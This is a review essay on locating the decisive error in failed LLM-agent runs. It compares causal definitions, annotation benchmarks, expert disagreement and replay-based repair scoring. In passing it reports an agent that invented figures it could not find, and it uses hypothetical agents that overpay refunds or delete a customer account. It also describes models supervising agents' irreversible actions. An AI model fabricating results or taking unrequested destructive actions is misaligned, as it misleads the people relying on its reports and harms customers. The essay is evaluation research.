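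Halpern's definition, which revises earlier work with Judea Pearl, has three conditions. First, the suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, some change to the cause would have prevented the outcome if we hold a chosen set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were. Third, no smaller part of the cause would meet the first two conditions. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

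*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies these ideas to agents that act over many steps. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always poisons it at the second chance if it is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing the death would require changing both decisions, so under the but-for test the cause is a strange pair, poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time. In the refund run, the equivalent pair would be opening the old policy at step 2 and looking up the order at step 3, even though nobody would blame the lookup.

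They solve this by allowing an action to be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the imagined run as in the real one. If the agent had not opened the old policy at step 2, it would have had different information at step 3, so the lookup at step 3 is treated as a background condition and step 2 as the cause.

Halpern's method of holding facts fixed can also go wrong when agents react to each other. In a second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching puts poison in the wine. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed, the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, so Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject Halpern's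 answer because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

Language-model agents respond to almost everything earlier in the run, so it is rarely realistic to hold their later actions fixed after correcting a step. We would have to imagine an agent that reads the current policy and still pays $80. As with value loss, the practical choice is whether to assume that an ideal successor or the same agent continues the run. Assuming an ideal successor avoids the problem of preemption but can count irrelevant mistakes as decisive. Assuming the same agent is more realistic, but it gives only a probability that the correction prevents the failure, since the same correction may rescue the run on one attempt and not on the next.

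### When two errors share the blame

Halpern also describes a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. In one version, the forest burns only if both happen, so removing either prevents the fire, and each is a cause. In the other, which philosophers call overdetermination, either is enough. Without one of them, the forest still burns, so Halpern's definition counts the two together as the cause and each event as part of it.

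The refund run failed because the agent opened the old policy at step 2 and then didn't check its date at step 4. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so both are decisive, and only the rule about the earliest step separates them.

As an example of overdetermination, suppose that at step 6 the agent also permanently deletes the customer's account, and would do so even if it had paid the right amount. Correcting only one of these two errors would not make the run succeed. If the same agent continues after the correction, the run may therefore have no decisive step.

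Zhang and colleagues' definition still selects step 2 here, because the corrections that follow also remove the deletion. The deletion can never be decisive, since the $80 is already gone by step 6. This makes the answer unhelpful, because an engineer who fixes only the decisive step could see the next run fail from an error missing from the answer key.

Philosophers have also proposed degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, observe that each person who votes for the winner of an election is less responsible after an 11–0 win than after a 6–5 win. They measure responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other votes or events that must change before the outcome depends on the one in question. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to both elections. In the 11–0 vote, five others must change sides before the outcome depends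 on any one vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, it is 1 for each voter on the winning side. By the same reasoning, two errors get 1/2 each if either alone would ruin a run, and 1 each if the run fails only when both occur. An engineer can use this to tell whether fixing one error is enough.

Finding an actual cause requires a complete model of how each event depends on the others. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause in such a model, and shows that it is practical for up to 15 variables. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent, whose runs often exceed 40 steps.

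There is some evidence that a single correction is often enough to repair a failed run. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest three small corrections for each step it examined, and counted a step as responsible if any of them turned failure into success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, and in most of these only one or two steps counted as responsible. But on three of their four sets of tasks, they predicted the new result instead of rerunning the steps. The other 57% of runs may have needed several corrections at once, or the right correction may not have been among the three suggestions.

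### Splitting the credit

An evaluator can divide the blame among steps instead of choosing one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this by repeatedly rerunning the agent from a given step, letting it decide again and continue. If the bad result becomes less common, the step contributed to the failure.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process with a known answer. The result is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, and the third step has no effect. In the run to be explained, both went wrong. If the process repeats either step, it goes wrong again with probability *q*. Shah gives the true total effect as 1 − *q*² = 0.91, which implies that *q* is 0.3. The chance of a bad result then depends on which of the original bad actions we keep:

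| Bad actions kept | Chance of a bad result |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.30 |
| Only the second | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Repeating both steps lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Repeating only the first step, with the second kept bad, lowers it from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. Repeating only the second step has the same effect. These two effects add up to 1.40, more than the total of 0.91, because the failure occurs only when both steps are bad. Correcting either step is enough to prevent it, so the sum double-counts the cases where repeating would correct both.

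Shah's own single-step method overcounts for another reason. Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so by the same arithmetic the first step gets 0.91 and the second 0.70, for a total of 1.61. An early step that does nothing can appear important because repeating it gives the agent another try at the step that matters.

Measuring each step after repeating the other one gives 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 each, or 0.42 in total, which is too little. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a step's effect over every order in which we could put the bad actions back. Here each step gets the average of 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455, and the two add up to exactly 0.91. Shah's program estimates the value from random samples. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step almost nothing, for a total of 0.909.

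This division is fair, but it doesn't show what to repair. Suppose either error alone had been enough to cause the bad result. The chance of a bad result would be 0.51 if neither bad action were kept and 1 if either or both were, so each step would get a Shapley value of 0.245. The steps again share the credit equally, but an engineer would now have to fix both instead of one.

The method also shares a weakness with value loss. If the agent makes the same two mistakes every time, *q* is 1, the total effect is zero, and neither step gets any credit. Keeping a later action while changing an earlier one can produce the unrealistic run described above, in which the agent reads the current policy and still pays $80. Shah's check with known answers tests the arithmetic well, but it used short artificial processes, not real agents in long runs.

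### Why the earliest?

When there are several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the principal cause, without arguing for that choice. One reason to do so is that later steps often just carry out an earlier mistake, as when the film team reported a count that was already wrong. Another is that preventing the first error may prevent all the rest. *LongRCA Bench* applies the same rule to checks, so if a later verifier misses an error, the blame stays with the step that introduced it.

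That rule is hard to defend when the verifier's only job was to check. Suppose the shop adds a verifier to confirm the policy's date before every payment, and it approves everything without looking. It always acts after the mistake it should have caught, so under the earliest-step rule it would never be blamed for missing one. Someone could read an answer key covering a thousand failed runs and not learn that the verifier is useless. Yet fixing the verifier might be the best repair, because it could then catch wrong policies whatever their source.

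It is also unclear why the search for the earliest cause should stop at the agent's first action. Someone at the shop left the old policy in the files, and the search tool may have listed it first. *SearchAuditor* only allows a step by the agent as the answer, never a message from the user, the system or a tool. This restriction makes sense for comparing evaluators on agent errors, but it always puts the blame on the agent.

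Other methods break ties differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset principles to separate the step that introduced an error from steps that carried it out or exposed it. Deng and colleagues compare how directly each step explains the failed run. Even annotators following the Who&When guidelines choose the agent that made the most serious mistake instead of applying the formula. If one agent makes a small decisive mistake at step 3 and another makes a grave one at step 8, these annotators would choose step 8, although the formula selects step 3.

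### Agents that stop too soon

Some agents fail without doing anything harmful. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call a failed run an omission when the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. In one example, a customer wants to change an airline reservation. The agent looks up the customer's details, then transfers the case to a human without making the change. The tools report no error, and the reservation could still be changed.

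Naagarajan and Streif use "decisive step" for the step that makes the goal unreachable. By that definition an omission has no decisive step, so they label the point where the agent gave up instead, and say that this is a convention. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an omission can still have a decisive step, because replacing the transfer with the right action would lead to success. But the agent could have taken that action at several points, and the transfer is only the last of them.

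Missing actions are hard to spot in other runs too. The refund example lists the skipped date check as step 4, but a real record would go straight from the order lookup to the payment. To find the mistake, an evaluator has to know that a check belonged in between.

The convention for choosing the decisive step has a large effect on scores. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model, Mistral-Small-24B, to find the decisive step in failed runs by two airline agents. Its answers matched the labels 41% of the time for one agent and 5% for the other. When they told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Much of the model's apparent weakness at finding faults therefore came from using a different definition of the decisive step than the labels did.

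### Three answers for one refund

The refund run has a different decisive step under each of three reasonable rules:

| Rule | Answer | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | Step 2, opening the old policy | Preventing the problem, for example by deleting outdated policies |
| Largest value loss if the same agent continues | Step 4, skipping the date check (0.40, against 0.30 at step 2 and 0.20 at step 5) | Improving how the agent works |
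| Point of no return | Step 5, paying $80 | Deciding where a person must give approval |

Shah uses another rule, which selects the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. Its answer can depend on the number of reruns. At step 5, the refund agent has a 20% chance of rereading the policy and saving the run, so with enough reruns the rule selects step 5. With only ten reruns, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero, and the rule could easily select step 4.

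Studying the run further would not show which of these rules is correct. Halpern similarly writes of a definition of causation that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful". But a benchmark that accepts only one step has to be built on one rule, and it can mark a sound diagnosis wrong if the evaluator used a different one. An evaluator who names step 4 would score zero if the answer key names step 2, even though the shop could have prevented this overpayment by fixing either step.

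## Expert labels and why the experts disagree

Scoring a fault-finder requires an answer key, and the most trusted keys come from experts who read failed runs one at a time. The work is slow, and experts working separately often mark different steps. If they disagree because they are missing things, more careful labelling would fix the key. But if they have different and equally good ideas about how the agent should have done the task, scoring against a key with one answer per run will count some sound diagnoses as wrong, however careful the experts are.

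### How three experts labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each of 126 runs, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and are up to 130 steps long. The tasks are questions that take several steps to answer, often with web searches.

Three experts in AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds:

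1. They divided the runs equally, so one expert labelled each run. That expert chose the agent most responsible, then the step, wrote down the reason and noted any doubt.
2. All three discussed the doubtful labels until everyone was persuaded. They did not settle these by majority vote.
3. Each expert checked another's labels and reopened any that seemed inconsistent with the shared guidelines.

This took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They spent some of that time checking outside sources. For example, when an agent doesn't find the information it needs on a website, the expert has to visit the site to see whether the information was there. The experts were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person.

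In the second round, experts did not have to discuss labels they felt sure of, so at least 70% of the labels began as one person's confident opinion. A second expert looked at these only in the third round, with the answer already filled in. Accepting a plausible answer is easier than noticing that you would have chosen another, so the final labels don't show how often these experts would have agreed if they had worked separately.

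The first scores against this key, in 2025, were poor. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for naming the step was right in 14.2%. Those numbers are now history. When GPT-4o read each whole record without knowing the correct answer to the task, it found the labelled step in 13.5% of the CaptainAgent runs and 3.5% of the Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team behind *TRAJDEBUG* tested in much the same way in 2026, found 46.8% and 27.6%. In October 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reported 47.6% and 34.5% for a method that uses the internal signals of a small open model, tested on half of the runs. (Part of any such score can come from guessing by position.)

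### Every wrong action, or the one that mattered

For the dataset MP-Bench, published in March 2026, In and colleagues recruited three freelance experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, after an interview and a trial round of labelling. Each expert labelled all 289 runs alone, which took about 346 hours in total. The runs came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, as in Who&When. At every step, the expert decided whether the agent's action was wrong and, if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done.

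Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues asked for the one wrong action that decided the run's outcome, while In and colleagues asked for every wrong action, including repeats of the same mistake. Failed runs contain many wrong actions. In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues' annotators marked an average of 5.68 errors per run. Madvil and colleagues describe one TRAIL run in which the agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video. It searched badly, failed to adapt after repeated errors, made a malformed tool call and finally invented the figures. The annotators recorded all four problems. An answer key with one error per run would have to omit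 three of them, and it is not obvious which one it should keep.

Most errors do no lasting damage. In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG*, three computer science undergraduates reviewed 50 failed runs, and a step counted as an error only if all three marked it and cited specific evidence. They still found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. The agent later repaired 62% of these, not counting the critical error in each run.

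Two experts in the study by In and colleagues could agree on what ruined a run and still disagree about whether a clumsy search ten steps earlier counted as a mistake. The 56.1% figure measures disagreement about what counts as a mistake, so it probably overstates disagreement about which step was decisive.

### What the annotators could see

Experts also disagree because the records are incomplete. Who&When contains what each agent produced, but not the full instructions, messages and tool results it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone.

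In the refund run, for example, the choice between steps 2 and 4 can depend on whether the search tool displayed the policy's date. If the record doesn't show whether it did, two careful annotators may guess differently and blame different steps. MP-Bench appears to have the same gap, since the files that In and colleagues gave their experts list each agent's actions but not its inputs.

Chen and colleagues' own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems: CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a software engineering agent called SWE-Agent. Each record includes every agent's inputs and outputs, along with the system's settings and design. Given the full records, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps identified the responsible agent in 66% of runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs and system information, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues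 did not run the same comparison on people, so the benefit to human annotators is an inference from the 21% estimate, though a fairly safe one.

Chen and colleagues measured how far their three annotators agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper also says that the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves.

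TraceElephant's annotators also followed a different rule from Zhang and colleagues' experts. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a verifier missed a mistake it was supposed to catch, they attributed the failure to the verifier. For the refund run, this rule gives step 5, the payment, while the Who&When definition gives step 2. Two teams using different rules could therefore produce contradictory answer keys, even if the annotators within each team agreed perfectly.

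### When annotators start from the same suggestions

Labelling from scratch takes a lot of work, so some researchers have language models suggest labels first. For TrajErrBench, the dataset of 486 failed runs that accompanies *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators labelled each run after seeing the steps that three language models proposed. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then independently checked and finalised them.

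| Dataset | What people labelled | Starting point | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG* pilot | Every error | No model suggestions reported | Kappa 0.54 |
| TraceElephant | Decisive step | No model suggestions reported | Alpha 0.64 |
| TrajErrBench, coding | Decisive step | Three models' suggestions | Kappa 0.67 |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | Decisive step | Three models' suggestions | Kappa 0.91 |
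| *Failure as a Process* | Several labels per run | One model's draft | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |

Annotators agreed more where they saw the same suggestions, as we would expect if the suggestions pulled them towards the same answers. The table can't prove this, because the tasks also differ. Customer service runs come with a written policy and a list of the database changes the agent failed to make, and both narrow the choice of decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* reports that, depending on the model, suggestions matched the final label 53% to 77% of the time for customer service and 31% to 56% for coding. So the annotators did not simply copy one model, but nobody knows what they would have chosen without suggestions.

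The 0.67 for coding also overstates agreement, because the team dropped 24 of the 110 runs after no two annotators chose the same step on them. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the dropped runs, where agreement was zero, lowers that to about 52%.

Language models also disagree when they label runs in place of people. Jin and colleagues had three models label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, two agreed on 346, and the other 384 needed manual review. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 96 runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and rated its confidence as high for only 38.

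### Noise or several legitimate views

Experts may disagree because each run has a right answer and they sometimes miss it. They get tired, skim a long tool result or misunderstand what an agent was doing. If so, disagreement is noise, and researchers should reduce it by adding annotators, taking votes or talking through the hard cases.

In and colleagues argue instead that experts can have different and equally defensible ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task, like the two analysts who disagreed about searching the web before writing code. On this view, using a vote or discussion to settle on one answer loses true information about the run.

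The MP-Bench figures fit either reading. Suppose a set of runs has 18 obvious faults, each of which an expert notices 90% of the time, and 126 subtle ones, each of which an expert notices 30% of the time. Three experts label the runs separately, share the same view of what counts as a fault, and never mark anything by mistake. On average, all three will mark about 16% of the steps that anyone marks, exactly two will mark 28%, and only one will mark 56%. Experts with no difference in perspective could therefore produce almost exactly the MP-Bench result.

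Experts could plausibly miss this much. The Magentic-One runs in MP-Bench average 33 steps, and each expert spent about 31 minutes on a run, which leaves less than a minute per step to read the material, judge the action and write down what was wrong with it.

There is also some evidence for the plural reading. Agreement was highest on customer service tasks, where a written policy says what the agent should do, so experts have less room to prefer different strategies. But those runs were also much shorter than the coding runs, at about 29 steps compared with 120, so experts had less to overlook.

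Discussion makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues' annotators talked until every final label was unanimous, although their agreement on the step had been only 0.64 beforehand. Somebody who downloads the finished labels sees one answer per run and can't tell which ones were disputed. Some of the discussions must have corrected plain oversights, such as a line that one annotator had missed, but others may have ended because one person argued better or cared more. Publishing each annotator's first label next to the agreed one would show how often people changed their minds, and it would take almost no extra work.

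### Is a key with many answers fairer or just easier?

In and colleagues keep the disagreement and build it into the score. They rank the steps of each run by how many experts marked them, then compare that ranking with the evaluator's. The measure is called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, and comes from research on search engines. In its simpler version, each step on the evaluator's list earns a gain *g*, here the number of experts who marked it, and steps lower down the list count for less:

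DCG = *g*<sub>1</sub>/log<sub>2</sub>2 + *g*<sub>2</sub>/log<sub>2</sub>3 + *g*<sub>3</sub>/log<sub>2</sub>4 + …

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible list gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose three experts label the refund run. All three mark step 4, two mark step 2 and one marks step 5. The best ranking is 4, 2, 5, with a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. An evaluator that ranks them 2, 4, 5 gets 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, so its score is 4.39 / 4.76 = 0.92. If the answer key had contained only step 4, that evaluator's first choice would have scored zero. The higher score seems fairer, since the evaluator found every step the experts marked and only swapped the first two.

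But the measure can also give high scores to evaluators that know nothing, because a wrong step lowers the score only if it pushes a right one down the list. In this example, an evaluator that lists all six steps in random order scores 0.69 on average when the whole list counts. A score of 0.7 on a short run could therefore mean very little, so readers should compare the score with a random baseline.

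In and colleagues compared models' answers with random ones. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, against 0.13 for random answers, and 0.79 on the short CaptainAgent runs, against 0.31. These scores count the first five steps listed and give extra weight to steps that several experts marked. The models clearly find many of the steps that experts mark.

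From this, In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its single-answer key and not from weakness in the models. That conclusion goes too far, because they changed the runs, the question, the scoring and the models all at once. GPT-4o, which produced the main Who&When results, is not among the models they tested. To isolate the effect of the key, they would need to score the same answers from the same models both ways.

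Later results also count against the claim. The Who&When key has not changed since 2025, yet the scores of models that read a whole record have more than tripled. The earlier models were evidently missing answers that a better model could find, unless the newer ones were trained on the published labels. TraceElephant's results also count against the claim. With dozens of steps to choose from, people seldom agree by chance, so an alpha of 0.64 suggests that two annotators picked the same step about two-thirds of the time. An evaluator as good as one of those experts might then score about 65% against a single-answer key. Judging such scores against 100% is therefore unfair to the evaluator, but GPT-4o's 30% was still far below 65%.

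In and colleagues also treat the variation between repeated runs of one model as a sign of different perspectives. That variation looks more like noise, since the same model was reading the same record. When they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both zero and the highest setting they tried. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained from some randomness. Combining models from different companies helped more, raising the best score on Magentic-One runs from 0.44 to about 0.50. The improvement may well come from different models contributing different views, but averaging several judges that make unrelated mistakes would also produce it.

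Even the ranking fits better with the view that disagreement is noise. It puts steps that only one expert marked at the bottom, which makes sense if lone marks are mostly slips. But if each expert's view is equally legitimate, the lone expert may just be the only one who expected a different strategy, which seems a poor reason to treat the step as less urgent to fix.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

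The cheapest way to tell the two readings apart would be to have the same experts label the same runs again a few months later, without seeing their first answers. If the disagreement comes from stable differences of view, experts should match themselves far more often than they match each other. In the invented example with 18 obvious and 126 subtle faults, by contrast, an expert would repeat only about 48% of their own marks, the same rate at which they match a colleague's.

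A second experiment would tell half of the experts that the agents were supposed to search the web first, while the other half labeled the runs as before. If the informed experts agreed with each other much more often than the uninformed ones did, differences over strategy would be a large part of the problem, and researchers could fix that part by writing the intended strategy into the task. If the agreement rates were about the same, the more likely cause would be experts overlooking things or lacking information.

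Neither experiment would show that an expert is right. Someone who misunderstands how a search tool works will make the same mistake six months later and seem to have a consistent point of view. To find out whether a view is legitimate, somebody has to try the correction the expert proposes. MP-Bench already describes what the agent should have done at every marked step, so much of the material for this test exists.

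Suppose one expert blames step 2 of the refund run, a second blames step 4, and a third blames step 3, where the agent looked up the order. An engineer returns the agent to each step, makes the suggested change and lets it continue. If opening the current policy and checking the date each lead to a $50 refund, the first two experts were both right, and an answer key that accepts only one of their answers is too narrow. If the agent still pays $80 after a different order lookup, the third expert was probably wrong. The engineer would have to repeat each attempt several times, because the agent sometimes recovers without help.

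## Replaying the run to test a diagnosis

An evaluator can test a diagnosis by replaying the run instead of comparing the diagnosis with an expert's label. To replay a run, the evaluator restores it to an earlier point, changes one action and lets the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds much more often than it would have without the change, the correction works, even if no annotator would have chosen that step.

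### One correction, minus luck

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score language models that diagnose failed runs. The model reads the run and names one step and one replacement action. The scoring then goes as follows:

1. Restore everything to the state just before the chosen step.
2. Carry out the replacement action instead of the agent's own, and show the agent the result.
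3. Let the same agent continue alone until it finishes.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agent may act differently each time, and record how often it succeeds.
5. Do the same again with the agent's original action. This is the placebo rerun.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's success rate.

In symbols, *t* is the chosen step, *a′* is the replacement action and a<sub>t</sub> is the agent's original action. Y<sub>j</sub> is 1 if continuation number *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is the number of continuations, which Canale and Soulis set at five:

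ρ(*t*, *a′*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> Y<sub>j</sub>(*t*, *a′*) − (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> Y<sub>j</sub>(*t*, a<sub>t</sub>)

They call this score causal repair and report it in percentage points.

The placebo, a replay that keeps the original step, matters because agents often recover on a second attempt. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) replayed failed runs of several multi-agent systems, with and without correcting a local error. On one set of maths problems, the agents succeeded in 42.1% of placebo replays and 49.4% of corrected ones. The corrections added only 7.3 points, which could be due to chance, but without the placebo they would seem to have rescued about half of the failures. With a different system and a set of exam questions, the agents succeeded in 1% of placebo replays and 47.2% of corrected ones, so nearly all of those recoveries came from the corrections.

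Bonagiri and colleagues count a step as responsible if any one of three corrections leads to success, but they don't test a placebo change for comparison. If an agent acts differently each time, useless corrections would often appear to work under this rule. For example, if the refund agent has a 60% chance of recovering after step 2, three pointless changes there would produce at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³).

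An agent can also reach an accepted answer without fixing anything. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. In a complete rerun the agents still lacked it, but they correctly answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns. A rerun can also fail by chance. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

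### The refund run under replay

Suppose an engineer replays the refund run many times from steps 2, 4 and 5. The placebo figures below are the chances of success after the agent's original action at each step, as in the earlier table of value losses. The success rates after correction are new assumptions.

| Step | Correction | Success after correction | Success after placebo | Repair score | Value loss, same agent |
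|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open the current policy | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.35** | 0.30 |
| 4 | Check the policy's date | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.75** | 0.40 |
| 5 | Pay $50 | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.20 |

The corrections at steps 2 and 4 work equally well, but the one at step 4 scores 0.40 higher because by then the agent is less likely to recover without help. Step 5 has the highest score, although the agent went wrong long before it. The highest score therefore marks the best step to correct, which can be far from where the error began.

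Canale and Soulis give an example in which an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. They explicitly accept a correction at either step as valid, arguing that an operator mainly cares whether a correction works. That is reasonable for a supervisor who can step in once, but an engineer who learns only that the agent should have refunded $50 can fix only that ticket.

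The correction at step 5 also contains the answer to the task. The evaluator has to work out the right refund to propose this correction, but it doesn't have to identify why the agent got the amount wrong. It could wrongly attribute the error to arithmetic and still score 1.00.

### Thirteen models in a simulated back office

Canale and Soulis ran their tests in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, internal documents, an outbox and stock in three warehouses. The agents had to compensate customers for late deliveries, carry out product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy alongside the current one, a second customer with the same name, or an earlier refund that the agent has to deduct. In the hardest tasks, some information, such as a handwritten delivery date, appears only in images. A program compares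 the final state with the correct one, down to the cent, so scoring needs no expert or LLM judge.

The simulation is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. To restore a state, the software repeats every recorded action from the beginning and confirms that each observation matches the original exactly.

Agents built on small models made 792 first attempts at these tasks. Canale and Soulis set aside the runs that hit technical errors or ran out of steps, which left 124 clean failures. They had the agents try those tasks twice more and kept the 78 runs where the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. They then replayed each of these runs five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything, and kept the 62 in which the agent recovered at most once. These 62 runs averaged 66 steps.

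Thirteen language models then diagnosed all 62 runs. The software discarded any explanatory text in the replacement action, so a model could not use it to guide the agent's next steps.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored +47.4 when Canale and Soulis raised its setting. As a check, they picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these replays, but the repair score was about zero, as it should be.

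Of the 62 runs, there were 5 that no model repaired. One correction is probably not enough to fix some failures. The 13 runs in which the checker found at least three kinds of error averaged 13.4 points, compared with 71.3 for the three runs whose only error was a missing refund.

One late-delivery run shows how much the choice of step and action matters. The agent issued the right refunds, but the checker rejected its email to the customer. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Three models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to one or three successes, compared with none for the placebo. The remaining model changed a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. Every continuation then failed, while three of five placebo reruns succeeded, so this diagnosis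 scored −60.

An evaluator can do well on some labelled benchmarks by always naming the last step, but when Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol do this in replay, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. In the refund run, the agent's last step is to tell the customer that all is done, and replacing that step could not bring back the $80. The score stayed well above zero because the model could choose any action for the last step, and some runs had failed only because one action was missing at the end. The score combines skill at finding the step with skill at choosing the action, and this experiment shows that choosing the action can contribute a lot.

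Agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong also doesn't guarantee that a model can repair it. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often. This was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on repair.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures. Five models supervised runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action before the agent took it. Skill at explaining failures afterwards did not predict skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosis, but on the same 62 failed runs it dropped from 45.2 points to 30.6, the lowest of the five supervisors. It often stepped in early to make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no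 significant difference between them, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

### Using replay to find the origin

An evaluator can also look for the point where a run went wrong by replaying it unchanged and measuring the agent's chance of success at many steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents, defining the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in the agent's own chance of success. This drop is the value loss when the same agent continues, and in the refund run it is largest at step 4.

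Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. They also measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps, and found no drop at 64. They tested ten steps that a human annotator had marked, and five showed no drop.

These results are weaker evidence against the labels than they appear. The first mistake and the largest drop can occur at different steps, as steps 2 and 4 of the refund run show. Because the drop is a form of value loss, it also understates mistakes that an agent nearly always makes. Finally, the estimates are noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points, so a replay could easily miss a real drop of 10 points.

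However, the measurements were useful for deciding when to give up on a run. In an analysis of recorded runs, starting the task over at the point the measurements indicated raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas starting over where a language model had marked the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The drawback is that Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

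### Which failures replay can test

Canale and Soulis kept only half of their clean failures. They dropped those where the agent usually recovered anyway, because a correction could add little. This makes the measurements clearer but excludes occasional mistakes, which may be most of the mistakes a good agent makes. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts at 70 tasks produced only three systematic ones. None of the three qualified, because the agent recovered in 60% to 80% of the replays.

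Shen and colleagues had to select failures in nearly the opposite way. Their agent attempted each of 150 coding tasks eight times. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. They studied failures only from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, because if an agent has no chance of success at the start, that chance cannot fall later. ReplayRCA is therefore mostly about mistakes that agents make repeatedly, while Shen and colleagues' results are about mistakes that an agent sometimes avoids, so a finding from one may not hold for the other.

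Some runs are also excluded because nobody can reproduce them. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 70 of 94 runs exactly, and the others contained output that changed each time. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, measured recovery on 83 cases after excluding those where the replay failed. Runs that depend on changing websites or unreliable tools are probably the hardest to reproduce, so replay results may be least informative about them.

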